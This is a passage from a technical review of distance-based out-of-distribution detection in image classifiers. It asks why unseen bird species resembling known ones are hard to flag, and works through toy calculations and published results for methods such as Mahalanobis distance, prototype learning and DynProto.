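| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 50.7% | 76.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 75.4% |
| CIDER | 50.0% | 74.0% |

With the coarse label, every score was at about chance level. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks also differed in what else they had to learn. A further test removes that problem by training two networks on the same pictures, which show 300 objects in five styles, such as paintings and sketches. One network was trained to name the object and the other to name the style. Nearest neighbours detected unseen objects with an AUROC of 65.2% in the object network and 51.3% in the style network.

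The dog experiment also reproduces the gap between near and far classes. Using nearest neighbours, the network trained on breeds detected pictures of things other than dogs with an AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 75.4% for unseen breeds. Unseen breeds are harder to detect because they have many of the features that distinguish breeds, which something like an ice cream lacks.

This explanation works best when the labels are too coarse, so it applies less well to bird classifiers, which usually have species labels. Long and colleagues also provide evidence against blaming the embedding alone. They froze a network trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to separate known images from SSB-hard, the near-OOD set that OpenOOD uses. This probe reached 96.8%, while nearest neighbours reached 63.8% on the same embeddings. The probe's training data included half of the unknown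 images, so it probably contained other pictures of the classes used for testing. The probe could also separate ImageNet from ImageNet-V2, a later collection of the same classes, with an AUROC of 66.5%, so part of its success may come from differences in how people collected the images. Still, the embedding evidently contained much information that the nearest-neighbour distance did not capture.

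### Missing features and new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that logit-based detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. A network's features respond only to patterns it learned in training, so a marking that activates none of them does not change the embedding.

Suppose that a typical herring gull activates ten features with a strength of 1 each. A gull of an unseen species activates nine of them at the same strength and also has a mark that a birdwatcher would notice at once but no feature picks up. Its squared distance from the herring gull's prototype is 1, which comes entirely from the missing feature because the mark doesn't change any feature's value. An image of a house number that activates none of the ten is at a squared distance of 10.

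Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features responded above a fixed strength. Images of the known classes activated about ten features, and images of the other four classes activated about six. To check whether the missing features belonged to the object or its background, they used photographs with outlined objects and blurred only the object, so any feature whose response changed had to depend on it. In the image that scored as least familiar, object-related features lowered the logit by about 7.5 points in total, of which 6.2 came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. Across all 857 images of unseen classes, such features caused nearly all the variation in the score.

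They compare the effect to an experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

If the hypothesis is right, training on more classes should help, because the network learns more features that an unknown input might lack. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100 with ten known and ten unknown classes. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised the AUROC of the highest logit from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten known classes. Mahalanobis distance reached only 58.8% after the same extra training. They attribute this to the distance weighting features the same way for every class, while each logit has its own weights and can concentrate on the features that matter for its class.

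That comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of distances. Mahalanobis distance also scored 59.7% in their CIFAR-10 test, far below what others have obtained with it on CIFAR-10, and Müller and Hein showed that results can depend heavily on how the embeddings are scaled. The evidence on missing features is more convincing than the ranking of scores. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts from the same hypothesis and argues that detectors limited to familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new ones. An unseen gull is hard to detect for both reasons, because it has most of the familiar features and the detector may not register its new ones. Lang and colleagues call the result the familiarity trap.

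### Neural collapse and centre loss

Neural collapse, which Jia and colleagues blame for the crowding of part prototypes, does more than squeeze each class towards its mean. It also tends to spread the means out until every pair is separated by the same angle. In the ideal case, measured from the centre of all the means, the cosine of that angle is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1},$$

which for 200 species gives 90.3 degrees. Two similar gulls would then be as far apart as a gull and an owl.

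Collapse could help or harm a distance-based detector. It makes the known classes compact and leaves empty space between them, where unknown inputs might land. But it also removes variation within each class, so if the network treats an unseen gull species as a variation of a known one, it maps both to the same point.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested a loss that encourages this kind of compactness. Centre loss adds a penalty for the squared distance between an embedding and the centre of its class:

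$$\text{loss} = \text{CrsEnt} + \lambda\, \|\phi(x) - m_y\|_2^2$$

Here $m_y$ is the centre of the correct class and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray concludes that overly tight clusters shrink the margins between classes and distort the covariance used to compute Mahalanobis distance.

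It's plausible that collapse pulls unseen species towards known prototypes, but the centre-loss result is weak evidence for it. The drop was only about one point, and the test didn't include similar classes. The unknown images were house numbers, random noise and 50 CIFAR-100 classes that Ray chose because they had no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. The final score came from a small extra network that combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measures and had trained on some of the house numbers, so the drop might have little to do with distances. Ray also reviews a 2022 study by Haas and colleagues in which scaling embeddings to length 1 brought on collapse earlier and improved detection.

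### One matching part is enough

Part prototypes add another difficulty because a single part of the image can determine the score. In the ProtoPNet test on held-out birds, the score was the smallest of 73,500 distances, so a familiar wing, beak or even patch of foliage could make the whole photograph look familiar.

Known birds also get 73,500 chances of a close match, so the large number isn't harmful in itself. Unseen species are missed because the minimum distance depends only on the bird's most familiar part and ignores the unfamiliar parts that distinguish it from its relatives.

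A simplified model shows how much this costs. Suppose that every bird has $n = 5$ visible parts, and that each part has a distance to its closest prototype. For a known bird, all five distances come from the same distribution. An unseen species shares four parts with known species, so those four distances come from that distribution as well, while its fifth part is far from every prototype. Now pick one known and one unseen bird. Between them they have nine familiar parts, each equally likely to have the smallest distance, and five of the nine belong to the known bird. The AUROC is therefore 5/9, or 56%, however strange the fifth part is. If $m$ parts are unfamiliar, it becomes

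$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{n}{2n - m},$$

which is 63% for two unfamiliar parts and 71% for three.

A score that requires several parts to agree would notice the fifth part, but it would also react to parts that can't be seen. Suppose that each familiar part is hidden in 10% of photographs, independently of the others, and that a visible one always counts as a match. The detector accepts a bird if enough parts match:

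| Matches required | Known birds accepted | Unseen birds accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 65.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0% |

Requiring all five parts catches every unseen bird but rejects 41% of the known ones. Dietterich and Guyer found a similar problem with the highest logit, which adds up evidence from many features. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, because a known object without visible features looks much like an unknown one. They also note that a familiar object can prevent a new one in the same picture from being detected, which is the same failure as with parts, but with whole objects.

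Taking the minimum over parts can't be the only reason similar classes are missed. Nearest neighbours don't use this minimum, yet they also did poorly on new bird species from a known genus in tests by Lang and colleagues. CODE averages several part detectors per class and was also weak on held-out classes. Measuring how much the minimum adds to the problem would require scoring the same ProtoPNet on the same birds with and without it.

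### Small differences among many dimensions

Even if the embedding captures a difference between species, the distance to a prototype can obscure it by also including the variation within a species across every dimension. Suppose the embeddings of a known species follow a bell curve around their prototype in $D$ dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. Their squared distance to the prototype has a mean of $D$ and a variance of $2D$. If an unseen species has the same spread but its centre is a distance $\Delta$ from that prototype, its squared distance to the prototype has a mean of $D + \Delta^2$ and a variance of $2D + 4\Delta^2$.

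The difference between the means is $\Delta^2$, whatever the number of dimensions, but the random spread grows with $D$. If we treat both sets of squared distances as normally distributed,

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{D + \Delta^2}}\right).$$

For a shift of 4 in 8 dimensions, the fraction is 16/(2√24) = 1.63, which gives an AUROC of 95%. In 128 dimensions it is 16/(2√144) = 0.67, which gives 75%:

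| Dimensions | Shift of 4 | Shift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 128 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 1,024 | 60% | 98% |

The approximation is slightly too low in 8 dimensions, where the exact value for a shift of 4 is 96%. In 128 dimensions, a detector that accepts 95% of the known birds would also accept more than 70% of the unseen ones. Getting back to 95% would require increasing the shift from 4 to about 6.6.

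In this model, far classes stay easy to detect because their shift adds much more to the squared distance. A shift of 12 adds 144, nine times as much as a shift of 4, and is still detectable in 1,024 dimensions. A detector that knew the direction of the smaller shift could still detect it by measuring only along that direction, with an AUROC of 99.8% in any number of dimensions.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales every direction to a variance of 1, which is exactly the situation in the model.

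In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and computed Mahalanobis distance in the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions instead of all of them. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers among the networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown embeddings.

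But they needed the unknown images to find the directions and choose how many to keep. The best directions for one kind of unknown were poor for others. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen object classes, worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. A designer who doesn't know what the unseen species will look like can't tell which directions to keep.

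In another experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix fitted to a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. Detection improved at every step even though the fit to the known data got worse, so describing the known classes well is not enough to predict where unknown ones will be.

The calculation overstates the problem for a network whose embeddings vary in only a few directions, because most of its dimensions then add little to a Euclidean distance. An unseen species may also differ in several directions at once, and those shifts combine to increase the distance. Still, this explanation has the most direct experimental support of the five for distance scores, because changing only the directions while keeping the same embeddings made a large difference.

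### Variation within a species

Birds of one species can differ more from each other than from birds of another species. Male and female mallards look very different, young gulls are brown while adults are white and grey, and a bird in flight shows markings that are hidden when it perches.

Suppose the males of a known species have embeddings around (3, 0) and the females around (−3, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The class mean is (0, 0). An unseen species resembles the males but lies at (3, 2). It is only 2 from the known males, while the known males and females are 6 apart. A typical known bird is 3 from the class mean and a typical unseen bird is 3.6 from it, which gives an AUROC of about 80%. With one prototype for each sex, the typical distances to the nearest prototype would be about 0.6 and 2.1, and the AUROC would be 99%.

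Variation also differs between species, so a threshold wide enough for a species with several plumages is too wide for one in which all birds look alike. *GHOST*, a paper on open-set recognition, shows that performance can vary widely between classes. Its method therefore fits a separate bell curve to each class, with its own variance for every feature. Müller and Hein likewise found uneven false alarms on ImageNet. In a related result for scores based on logits, Li and colleagues found that predictions were much more uncertain for ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply than for other known images. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 60%.

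None of these results measures sex, age or pose in birds, so the evidence is indirect. There's also good reason to doubt that sex matters much in a well-trained network, because male and female mallards share a label and training therefore pulls them together. In the dog experiment, the network with a single class for dogs ignored even the differences between breeds.

If training does remove the variation within a known species, it may also remove details that distinguish that species from unseen ones. Suppose leg colour varies with age in a known gull. The network learns to ignore leg colour when identifying that gull, so an unseen gull that differs mainly in leg colour becomes harder to detect. Stronger training won't necessarily solve this problem, because it can shrink both the spread of a known class and the distance to similar unseen classes.

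### When known and unknown images coincide

Some photographs don't show the feature that distinguishes two similar classes. For example, if two gull species differ only in leg colour and the legs are under water, the same picture could show either species.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper from 2022, study this limit mathematically. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known data, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector as the number of training images grows. One algorithm has to do this for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. If $\alpha$ is the share of unknown inputs, a necessary condition is

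$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

Here $h$ is a detector, $R^{\text{in}}$ is its average error on known inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ is its average error on unknown inputs, and $R^{\alpha}$ is the weighted average of the two, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The term inf is the lowest value that any available detector can approach.

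With a single known class, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on known inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unknown inputs, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. If some images can be either known or unknown, no single detector avoids both kinds of error, so the left-hand side is above zero. The condition then fails, and detection is not learnable. The best decision for an ambiguous image depends on how common the unknown species is and what it looks like, which a detector cannot learn from photographs of known birds.

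Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown images never overlap, because a limited set of detectors can't handle every possible unknown. They also find conditions under which detection is learnable, and conclude that it is learnable in the far-OOD case, where images clearly differ from the known ones in class and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection without overlap can remain unlearnable even if the number of training images needed is allowed to vary between distributions. It also gives a learning method for cases where the known data fill a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and all unknown data lie outside it. An unseen species halfway between two known ones would fall inside that region and violate the condition.

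These theorems are about guarantees over families of distributions, so they don't predict how badly a detector will do on a particular set of birds. We can calculate the limit for the gull example if we suppose that the legs are hidden in 30% of the photographs of each species. The best possible detector recognises every unseen gull with visible legs. When it compares a known gull with an unseen one, it has to guess only if both have hidden legs, which happens in 9% of pairs. Half of those guesses are wrong on average, so its AUROC is 100% − 9%/2 = 95.5%. To accept 95% of the known gulls, a threshold has to accept the photographs with hidden legs, so the FPR95 is 30%. That is a serious error rate, but much lower than that of most detectors on held-out birds.

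The embedding can create more overlap. If the network discards leg colour, two gulls with visibly different leg colours can get the same embedding. No distance measure can then separate them, but a different network could. The embedding can't remove overlap already present in the photographs, because a network can't recover leg colour from a picture that doesn't show it.

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, tried to measure the two limits separately. First, he trained an ordinary network on the known classes and scored images by their highest logit. He then trained a random forest on the same embeddings with labelled examples of known and unknown classes, to estimate how much information the embeddings contained. Finally, he trained the network itself on all classes and repeated the second step. The AUROCs were:

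| Detector | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unknown | CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit, ordinary embedding | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Trained on unknowns, ordinary embedding | 90.5% | 78.9% |
| Trained on unknowns, embedding trained on all classes | 98.7% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the score lost 13 points that were available in the embedding, and the embedding lost another 8 that a network of the same design could have kept. The images themselves could account for only the few points that remained. On CIFAR-100, even the last detector was 19 points short of perfect. Some of that gap may come from images too small or too similar to tell apart, but the network and the random forest may also have fallen short of the best possible result. The experiment therefore gives only an upper estimate of the overlap in the data.

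### The argument that distance answers the wrong question

Li and colleagues go further and argue that no adjustment of the score can fix these difficulties. A distance-based detector measures whether an image's embedding is far from the embeddings of known images. In their view, this cannot reliably show whether the image comes from a different distribution, which is what the designer wants to know.

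The simplest demonstration is a network trained on only three classes of CIFAR-10, which were airplanes, cats and trucks. The network placed dogs among the cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Training never required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Scores based on logits depend on the same embedding, so they can't recover the missing information. They also don't separate uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether any label is right.

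The same criticism applies to several common fixes. An extra class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the unknowns that turn up later. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, a linear classifier trained on embeddings of both known and unknown inputs was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues treat that shortfall as irreducible for any detector that uses those embeddings.

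"Irreducible" is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't. The more pessimistic reading of the argument is also undermined if the shortfall is only a little over 5 points, because the embedding would then support an AUROC of nearly 95% on a hard near-OOD test, well above what current scores achieve. Much of the gap between current scores and that level comes from irrelevant directions, as in the calculation with 128 dimensions.

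The reply to the critique is that a better representation restores the signal. Training with breed labels made unseen dogs easier to detect, and training on more classes did the same for unseen objects in CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues partly agree, writing that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. To tell hundreds of gulls, terns and warblers apart, a network has to learn many of the small markings that an unseen species might show in a new combination.

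The critique is right that such training doesn't guarantee a large distance for the next species, and the experiments show that the score can miss information the embedding contains. Garrepalli trained the CIFAR-10 network to also reconstruct each image from its embedding. The random forest trained on unknown classes then improved from 90.5% to 98.3%, so the embedding held nearly all the information needed to recognise them. Detection by the highest logit, which used no examples of unknown classes, improved only from 77.6% to 78.7%.

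## Changing the prototypes, the distance or the features

Researchers have tried to improve distance-based detection in three ways. They train the network so that each known class clusters more tightly around its prototypes, change how the detector computes distance, or start from a network trained on a much wider range of images. They have tested most of these methods on CIFAR and ImageNet. The methods' usefulness for birds depends on how much of each gain remains on classes that resemble the known ones.

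### Tighter classes and prototypes further apart

CIDER, the method of Ming and colleagues, gives each of the $C$ classes one prototype of length 1 and trains the network with a loss in two parts:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln \frac{e^{\kappa\, z_i \cdot p_{y_i}}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\, z_i \cdot p_j}} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_c \ln\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} e^{\kappa\, p_c \cdot p_j}\right)$$

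The first part pulls each embedding $z_i$ towards the prototype of its class $y_i$. The second part gets smaller as the prototypes move apart, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Spreading the prototypes apart helps detect unknown birds that fall between two known species. If two gull prototypes are 30 degrees apart, a bird halfway between them has a cosine distance of only 0.03 to each. If training pushes the prototypes 90 degrees apart, a bird halfway between them has a distance of 0.29 to each. This doesn't help detect an unseen gull that resembles only one of the two.

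CIDER uses prototypes only during training. At test time, Ming and colleagues use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding. In OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, CIDER did 7 points better than the softmax score on far classes but 7 points worse on near ones.

PALM, the method from *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addresses variation within a class, such as the difference between male and female mallards. It gives each class several prototypes, usually six, and computes the class probability as

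$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\sum_k w_k^c\, e^{\kappa\, p_k^c \cdot z}}{\sum_j \sum_k w_k^j\, e^{\kappa\, p_k^j \cdot z}},$$

where $w_k^c$ says how strongly the image belongs to prototype $k$ of class $c$. A male mallard can then be close to one prototype without having to be close to the female one. PALM detects unknown images by Mahalanobis distance, so its prototypes also affect detection only by shaping the embedding.

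### Letting the number of prototypes vary

Six prototypes may be too many for some classes. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined a PALM network for CIFAR-100 and found that 55 of its 600 prototypes almost coincided with a prototype of another class, usually a similar one, as with leopard and tiger. If the prototypes of two known cat species can be this close, an unseen cat species is unlikely to be far enough from them to be detected.

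Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It embeds the training images with DINOv2, fits models with different numbers of clusters, and picks the number $k$ that minimises

$$N_k \ln n_c - 2 \ln \hat{L}_k.$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of parameters in a model with $k$ clusters, $n_c$ is the number of images in the class, and $\hat{L}_k$ is the model's highest likelihood. More clusters fit the images better but require more parameters.

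At test time, APEX uses the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and divides it by a measure of confidence in the class:

$$s(x) = \min_c \frac{d_M^2(z, m_c)}{1 + \alpha\, \text{Conf}(c)}$$

A class gets high confidence if its prototypes lie close to their own images and far from the prototypes of other classes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a squared distance of 100 shrinks to 57 for a class with a confidence of 1.5 and to 65 for one with 1.1. The detector is therefore stricter around classes with close neighbours, such as gulls, where it will reject more images of both unseen and known species.

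Adapting the number of prototypes to each class keeps most of its benefit even when the numbers are assigned to the wrong classes. Without the confidence term, the adaptive numbers lowered the average FPR95 on far images from PALM's 33.4% to 30.1%. When Peng and colleagues assigned the same numbers to the wrong classes, the average was 30.8%. The difference of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, although they call the correct assignment the cornerstone of the method.

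PID, the method in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, changes the number of prototypes during training instead. It splits a prototype in two when the embeddings assigned to it vary at least twice as much as is usual for that class. It then computes a ratio for each prototype:

$$B = \frac{\text{cosine distance to the nearest prototype of another class}}{\text{cosine distance to the nearest prototype of its own class}}$$

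PID deletes prototypes with $B$ below 2.5. On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class. With birds, this rule could remove useful prototypes. If a herring gull prototype is at a cosine distance of 0.3 from another herring gull prototype and 0.4 from a prototype of a different gull species, its $B$ is only 1.3. PID would delete it, even though both herring gull prototypes may describe real plumages.

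PID also detects with Mahalanobis distance. It measures this distance on embeddings from a layer before the one that contains the prototypes, so it can't use the prototypes directly. Its results depend heavily on the splitting factor. With a factor of 2.0, the average FPR95 on far images was 25.3%, but it was 36.7% with 1.9 and 38.6% with 2.1, both worse than PALM. Because such small changes eliminate PID's gain over PALM, the gain may not hold on other datasets.

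### One resized dataset in the near results

Both papers test networks trained on CIFAR-100 and use the same figures for earlier methods, so their results fit in one table. The far group has five sets of images. The near group has corrected copies of LSUN and ImageNet images, an older resized copy of ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10. The last two columns separate these sets (the fourth column is calculated from the published averages). The values are AUROCs:

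| Method | Far | Near, all four sets | Near, without the resized copy | CIFAR-10 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 74.6% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 86.1% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| CIDER | 87.2% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| PALM | 92.5% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| PID | 93.9% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 67.7% |
| APEX | 92.9% | 81.0% | 76.8% | – |

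The newer prototype methods are clearly better on far images, but on near images their small lead over nearest neighbours depends entirely on the resized copy, where PID reaches 96.0%. The PID paper attributes this to robustness against changes in style and texture. A simpler explanation is that the older resized copies contain visible artefacts, the reason Zhang and colleagues gave for excluding such images from OpenOOD.

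CIFAR-10 is the cleanest of the four near sets because it comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the order reverses, and PID does almost 9 points worse than the plain softmax score. This may be because similar unknown inputs also end up inside the tighter classes, which would follow from a neural-collapse argument, but the papers don't test this.

### Prototypes arranged in a tree

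CIDER pushes all classes apart, whether or not they are related. Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, instead place the prototypes according to a hierarchy of classes. They use hyperbolic space, which they represent as a ball of radius 1 with the distance

$$d(x, y) = \cosh^{-1}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|x-y\|^2}{(1-\|x\|^2)(1-\|y\|^2)}\right).$$

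In hyperbolic space, distances grow quickly towards the edge of the ball. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are each 2.94 from the centre and 5.20 from each other, so the direct route between them is 88% as long as the route through the centre, compared with 71% in ordinary space. This resembles a tree, where the route between two leaves runs through their common ancestor, so hyperbolic space can reproduce a tree's distances with little distortion.

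Kasarla and colleagues first position the prototypes so that the distances between them match the number of steps between their classes in the tree. An extra loss keeps classes at the same level equally far from the centre. They then fix the prototypes and train the network to place each image close to its class's prototype. They expect unknown images to fall between the known groups or near the centre, where the classifier is less certain.

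For the comparison with other prototype methods, they scored every network by nearest neighbours, with $k = 300$. This score uses the ordinary embeddings from before the step into hyperbolic space, so here too the prototypes matter only through training. CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes:

| Method | AUROC, mainly far images | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| PALM | 87.8% | 79.0% |
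| Hyperbolic prototypes | 89.5% | 78.5% |

The hyperbolic method performs best on far images and about as well as PALM on near ones. In a separate comparison with an ordinary network, it raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection on near images by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 6.8 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet, from 81.1% to 87.9%.

A test with held-out classes is more relevant to birds. Kasarla and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, used the other half as unknowns, and averaged over five splits. AUROC rose from 77.8% with an ordinary network to 82.6%, and FPR95 fell from 59.8% to 54.2%. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five, such as five kinds of tree, so if the halves were chosen at random, about 94% of the unknown classes would share a group with at least one known class. The gain therefore applies to similar classes, although an oak and a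 palm differ more than two gulls do. The test did not include CIDER or PALM.

With the hierarchy, when the network mistook an unknown class for a known one, the two were also closer together in the tree. For birds, this would mean mistaking an unseen gull for another gull more often than for a tern. That is useful for sorting photographs, but placing an unseen gull among the known gulls could make it harder to flag as unknown. The bird tests by Lang and colleagues suggest that this need not happen, since detection improved slightly even when training moved unseen species closer to their relatives.

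### Building prototypes of the unknown species

All the methods so far describe only the known classes. DynProto, from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, also builds prototypes for unknown classes from the images that arrive during use. It needs no labels for them and no further training:

1. For the first five batches of 512 images, a simple detector such as the softmax score picks out suspicious images.
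2. DynProto stores their embeddings in a separate list for each predicted class. Each list holds up to 30 embeddings, and new ones replace the oldest.
3. It groups similar embeddings in each list and averages each group into a prototype of something unknown.
4. It compares every new image with the means of the known classes and with the new prototypes.

The score measures how familiar an image is:

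$$F(x) = \frac{A}{A + 5B}, \qquad A = \sum_{\text{known}} e^{\kappa \cos(z,\, p_j)}, \qquad B = \sum_{\text{unknown}} e^{\kappa \cos(z,\, p_j)}$$

If an image has a total similarity of $A = 10$ to the known prototypes and $B = 1$ to the unknown ones, its score is 10/15, or 0.67. If $B$ is 4, the score falls to 10/30, or 0.33, even though the image is no farther from the known classes. A detector that has already stored easier photographs of an unknown gull species can therefore catch a gull of that species that closely resembles a herring gull.

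This addresses the premise that held-out images of known classes can't test, which is where the unknowns lie. With ImageNet as the known data, the average results on four far sets and the two near sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, were:

| Network and score | Far, AUROC / FPR95 | Near, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, highest softmax probability | 82.8% / 64.8% | 76.1% / 80.2% |
| ResNet-50, DynProto | 95.3% / 18.7% | 86.8% / 48.1% |
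| CLIP, class names (MCM) | 90.7% / 42.6% | 68.8% / 84.7% |
| CLIP, DynProto | 97.8% / 9.5% | 85.5% / 44.3% |

The near-OOD results are unusually good, but the comparison favours DynProto because the simple scores use only the image being tested. The comparison also depends on how many of the test images are unknown. SSB-hard has 49,000 images and ImageNet's test set has 50,000, so if the researchers mixed the full sets, about half of the images in the stream were unknown.

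Wu and colleagues tested the effect of making unknown images rarer, using pictures of textures, which are far-OOD, as the unknowns. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, FPR95 was 5.8%. It rose to 15.9% with 50 known images for every unknown one, 29.2% with 100 and 67.0% with 500. Over the same range, FPR95 stayed between 42% and 45% for NegLabel, a method that uses the names of unrelated things as fixed prototypes for the unknown.

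The researchers attribute the decline to the small variety of unknown images that DynProto can collect. Known images also get into the lists, because the starting threshold marks about 5% of them as suspicious. In a stream of 10,000 photographs with 20 of an unknown species, DynProto would store about 500 known birds and at most 20 unknown ones, if the lists had room for all of them. At least 96% of the stored embeddings would then come from known species, so the "unknown" prototypes would mostly describe young birds, odd poses and blurred pictures of known species.

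After the starting phase, DynProto chooses a new threshold for each batch by splitting the scores into two groups with as little variation within each as possible. This works when the scores of known and unknown images form two separate peaks. If nearly all the images are known and their scores follow a single bell curve, the best split runs through the middle and marks half of them as suspicious. Adding a few images of random noise provides scores for the second group, and this lowered the FPR95 at a ratio of 500 to 1 from 67% to 39%.

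A rare bird is harder to detect than a rare texture because the starting detector is likely to miss it. A detector that accepts 80% of unseen birds as known species will store only about four of the 20 photographs. If a species appears only once, there is also no earlier photograph to compare it with. DynProto therefore suits a camera that repeatedly records a common species missing from the list, but it is a poor choice for finding a bird that appears only once.

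### Subtracting the distance to the data as a whole

Relative Mahalanobis distance leaves the network unchanged. Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed it for near-OOD detection in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). The method fits one extra bell curve to all the training embeddings without regard to their classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes out the score, which in squared distances is

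$$s(x) = \min_c \left[d_M^2(z, m_c) - d_0^2(z)\right], \qquad d_0^2(z) = (z - m_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z - m_0),$$

where $m_0$ is the mean of all the embeddings and $\Sigma_0$ is their covariance around that mean.

The subtraction removes variation that has nothing to do with class. Suppose there are two equally common species with prototypes at −3 and 3 along the first axis and at 0 along the other 127. Within each species, the variance is 1 in every direction. Over all birds together, it is still 1 along the 127 axes but 10 along the first, because the distance between the species adds 9. Now compare a known bird with an unseen one:

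| | Known bird | Unseen bird |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the first axis | 3.5 | 0 |
| Sum of squares on the other axes | 140 | 120 |
| Squared distance to the nearest prototype | 0.25 + 140 = 140.25 | 9 + 120 = 129 |
| Squared distance to all the data | 1.23 + 140 = 141.23 | 0 + 120 = 120 |
| Relative distance | −0.98 | 9 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the unseen bird as more familiar than the known one, because the known bird happens to vary more along axes that don't matter. The relative distance cancels the contribution of those axes and ranks the two correctly. It directly addresses the problem of small differences among many dimensions.

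With 200 species, the class means differ along at most 199 directions, and only those directions affect the relative distance. In the earlier calculation, a shift of 4 in 1,024 dimensions gave an AUROC of 60%. If the shift lies entirely within the 199 directions and the known classes are far apart, the same calculation gives about 71%.

The cancellation also means that the relative distance can't detect a new marking if the network encodes it in a direction where the known species don't differ. For example, if an unseen bird matches a known prototype on the first axis but is 12 units away along such a direction, that shift adds 144 to both squared distances and disappears from the difference.

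Published results mostly fit this account. Ren and colleagues report that the relative distance improves on the plain distance for images, text and genetic sequences, with the largest gains, up to 15 points of AUROC, on genetic sequences. In OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, it improved on the plain distance by about 22 points for near out-of-distribution images and 12 for far ones.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) replaces the fixed covariance matrix with a dynamically adjusted one. Across four near-OOD results on a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 68.8% to 79.8% and lowered FPR95 from 73.3% to 62.5%. It also improved the relative distance.

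### Scaling the embeddings and comparing all the distances

Mahalanobis++ is the scaled version of Mahalanobis distance that Müller and Hein tested on ImageNet networks. It divides every embedding by its length before fitting the class means and the covariance:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z}{\|z\|_2}$$

This improves the fit of the bell-curve model, but it doesn't specifically address similar species, because it adds no information about the details that separate them.

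Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a second signal to the scaled distance. For a known image, they found that the distance to one class is usually much smaller than the distances to all the others. For unknown images, the distances tend to be more alike. MahaVar measures this with the variance across classes:

$$s(x) = \min_c d_c^2 - \alpha\, \text{Var}_c\left(d_c^2\right)$$

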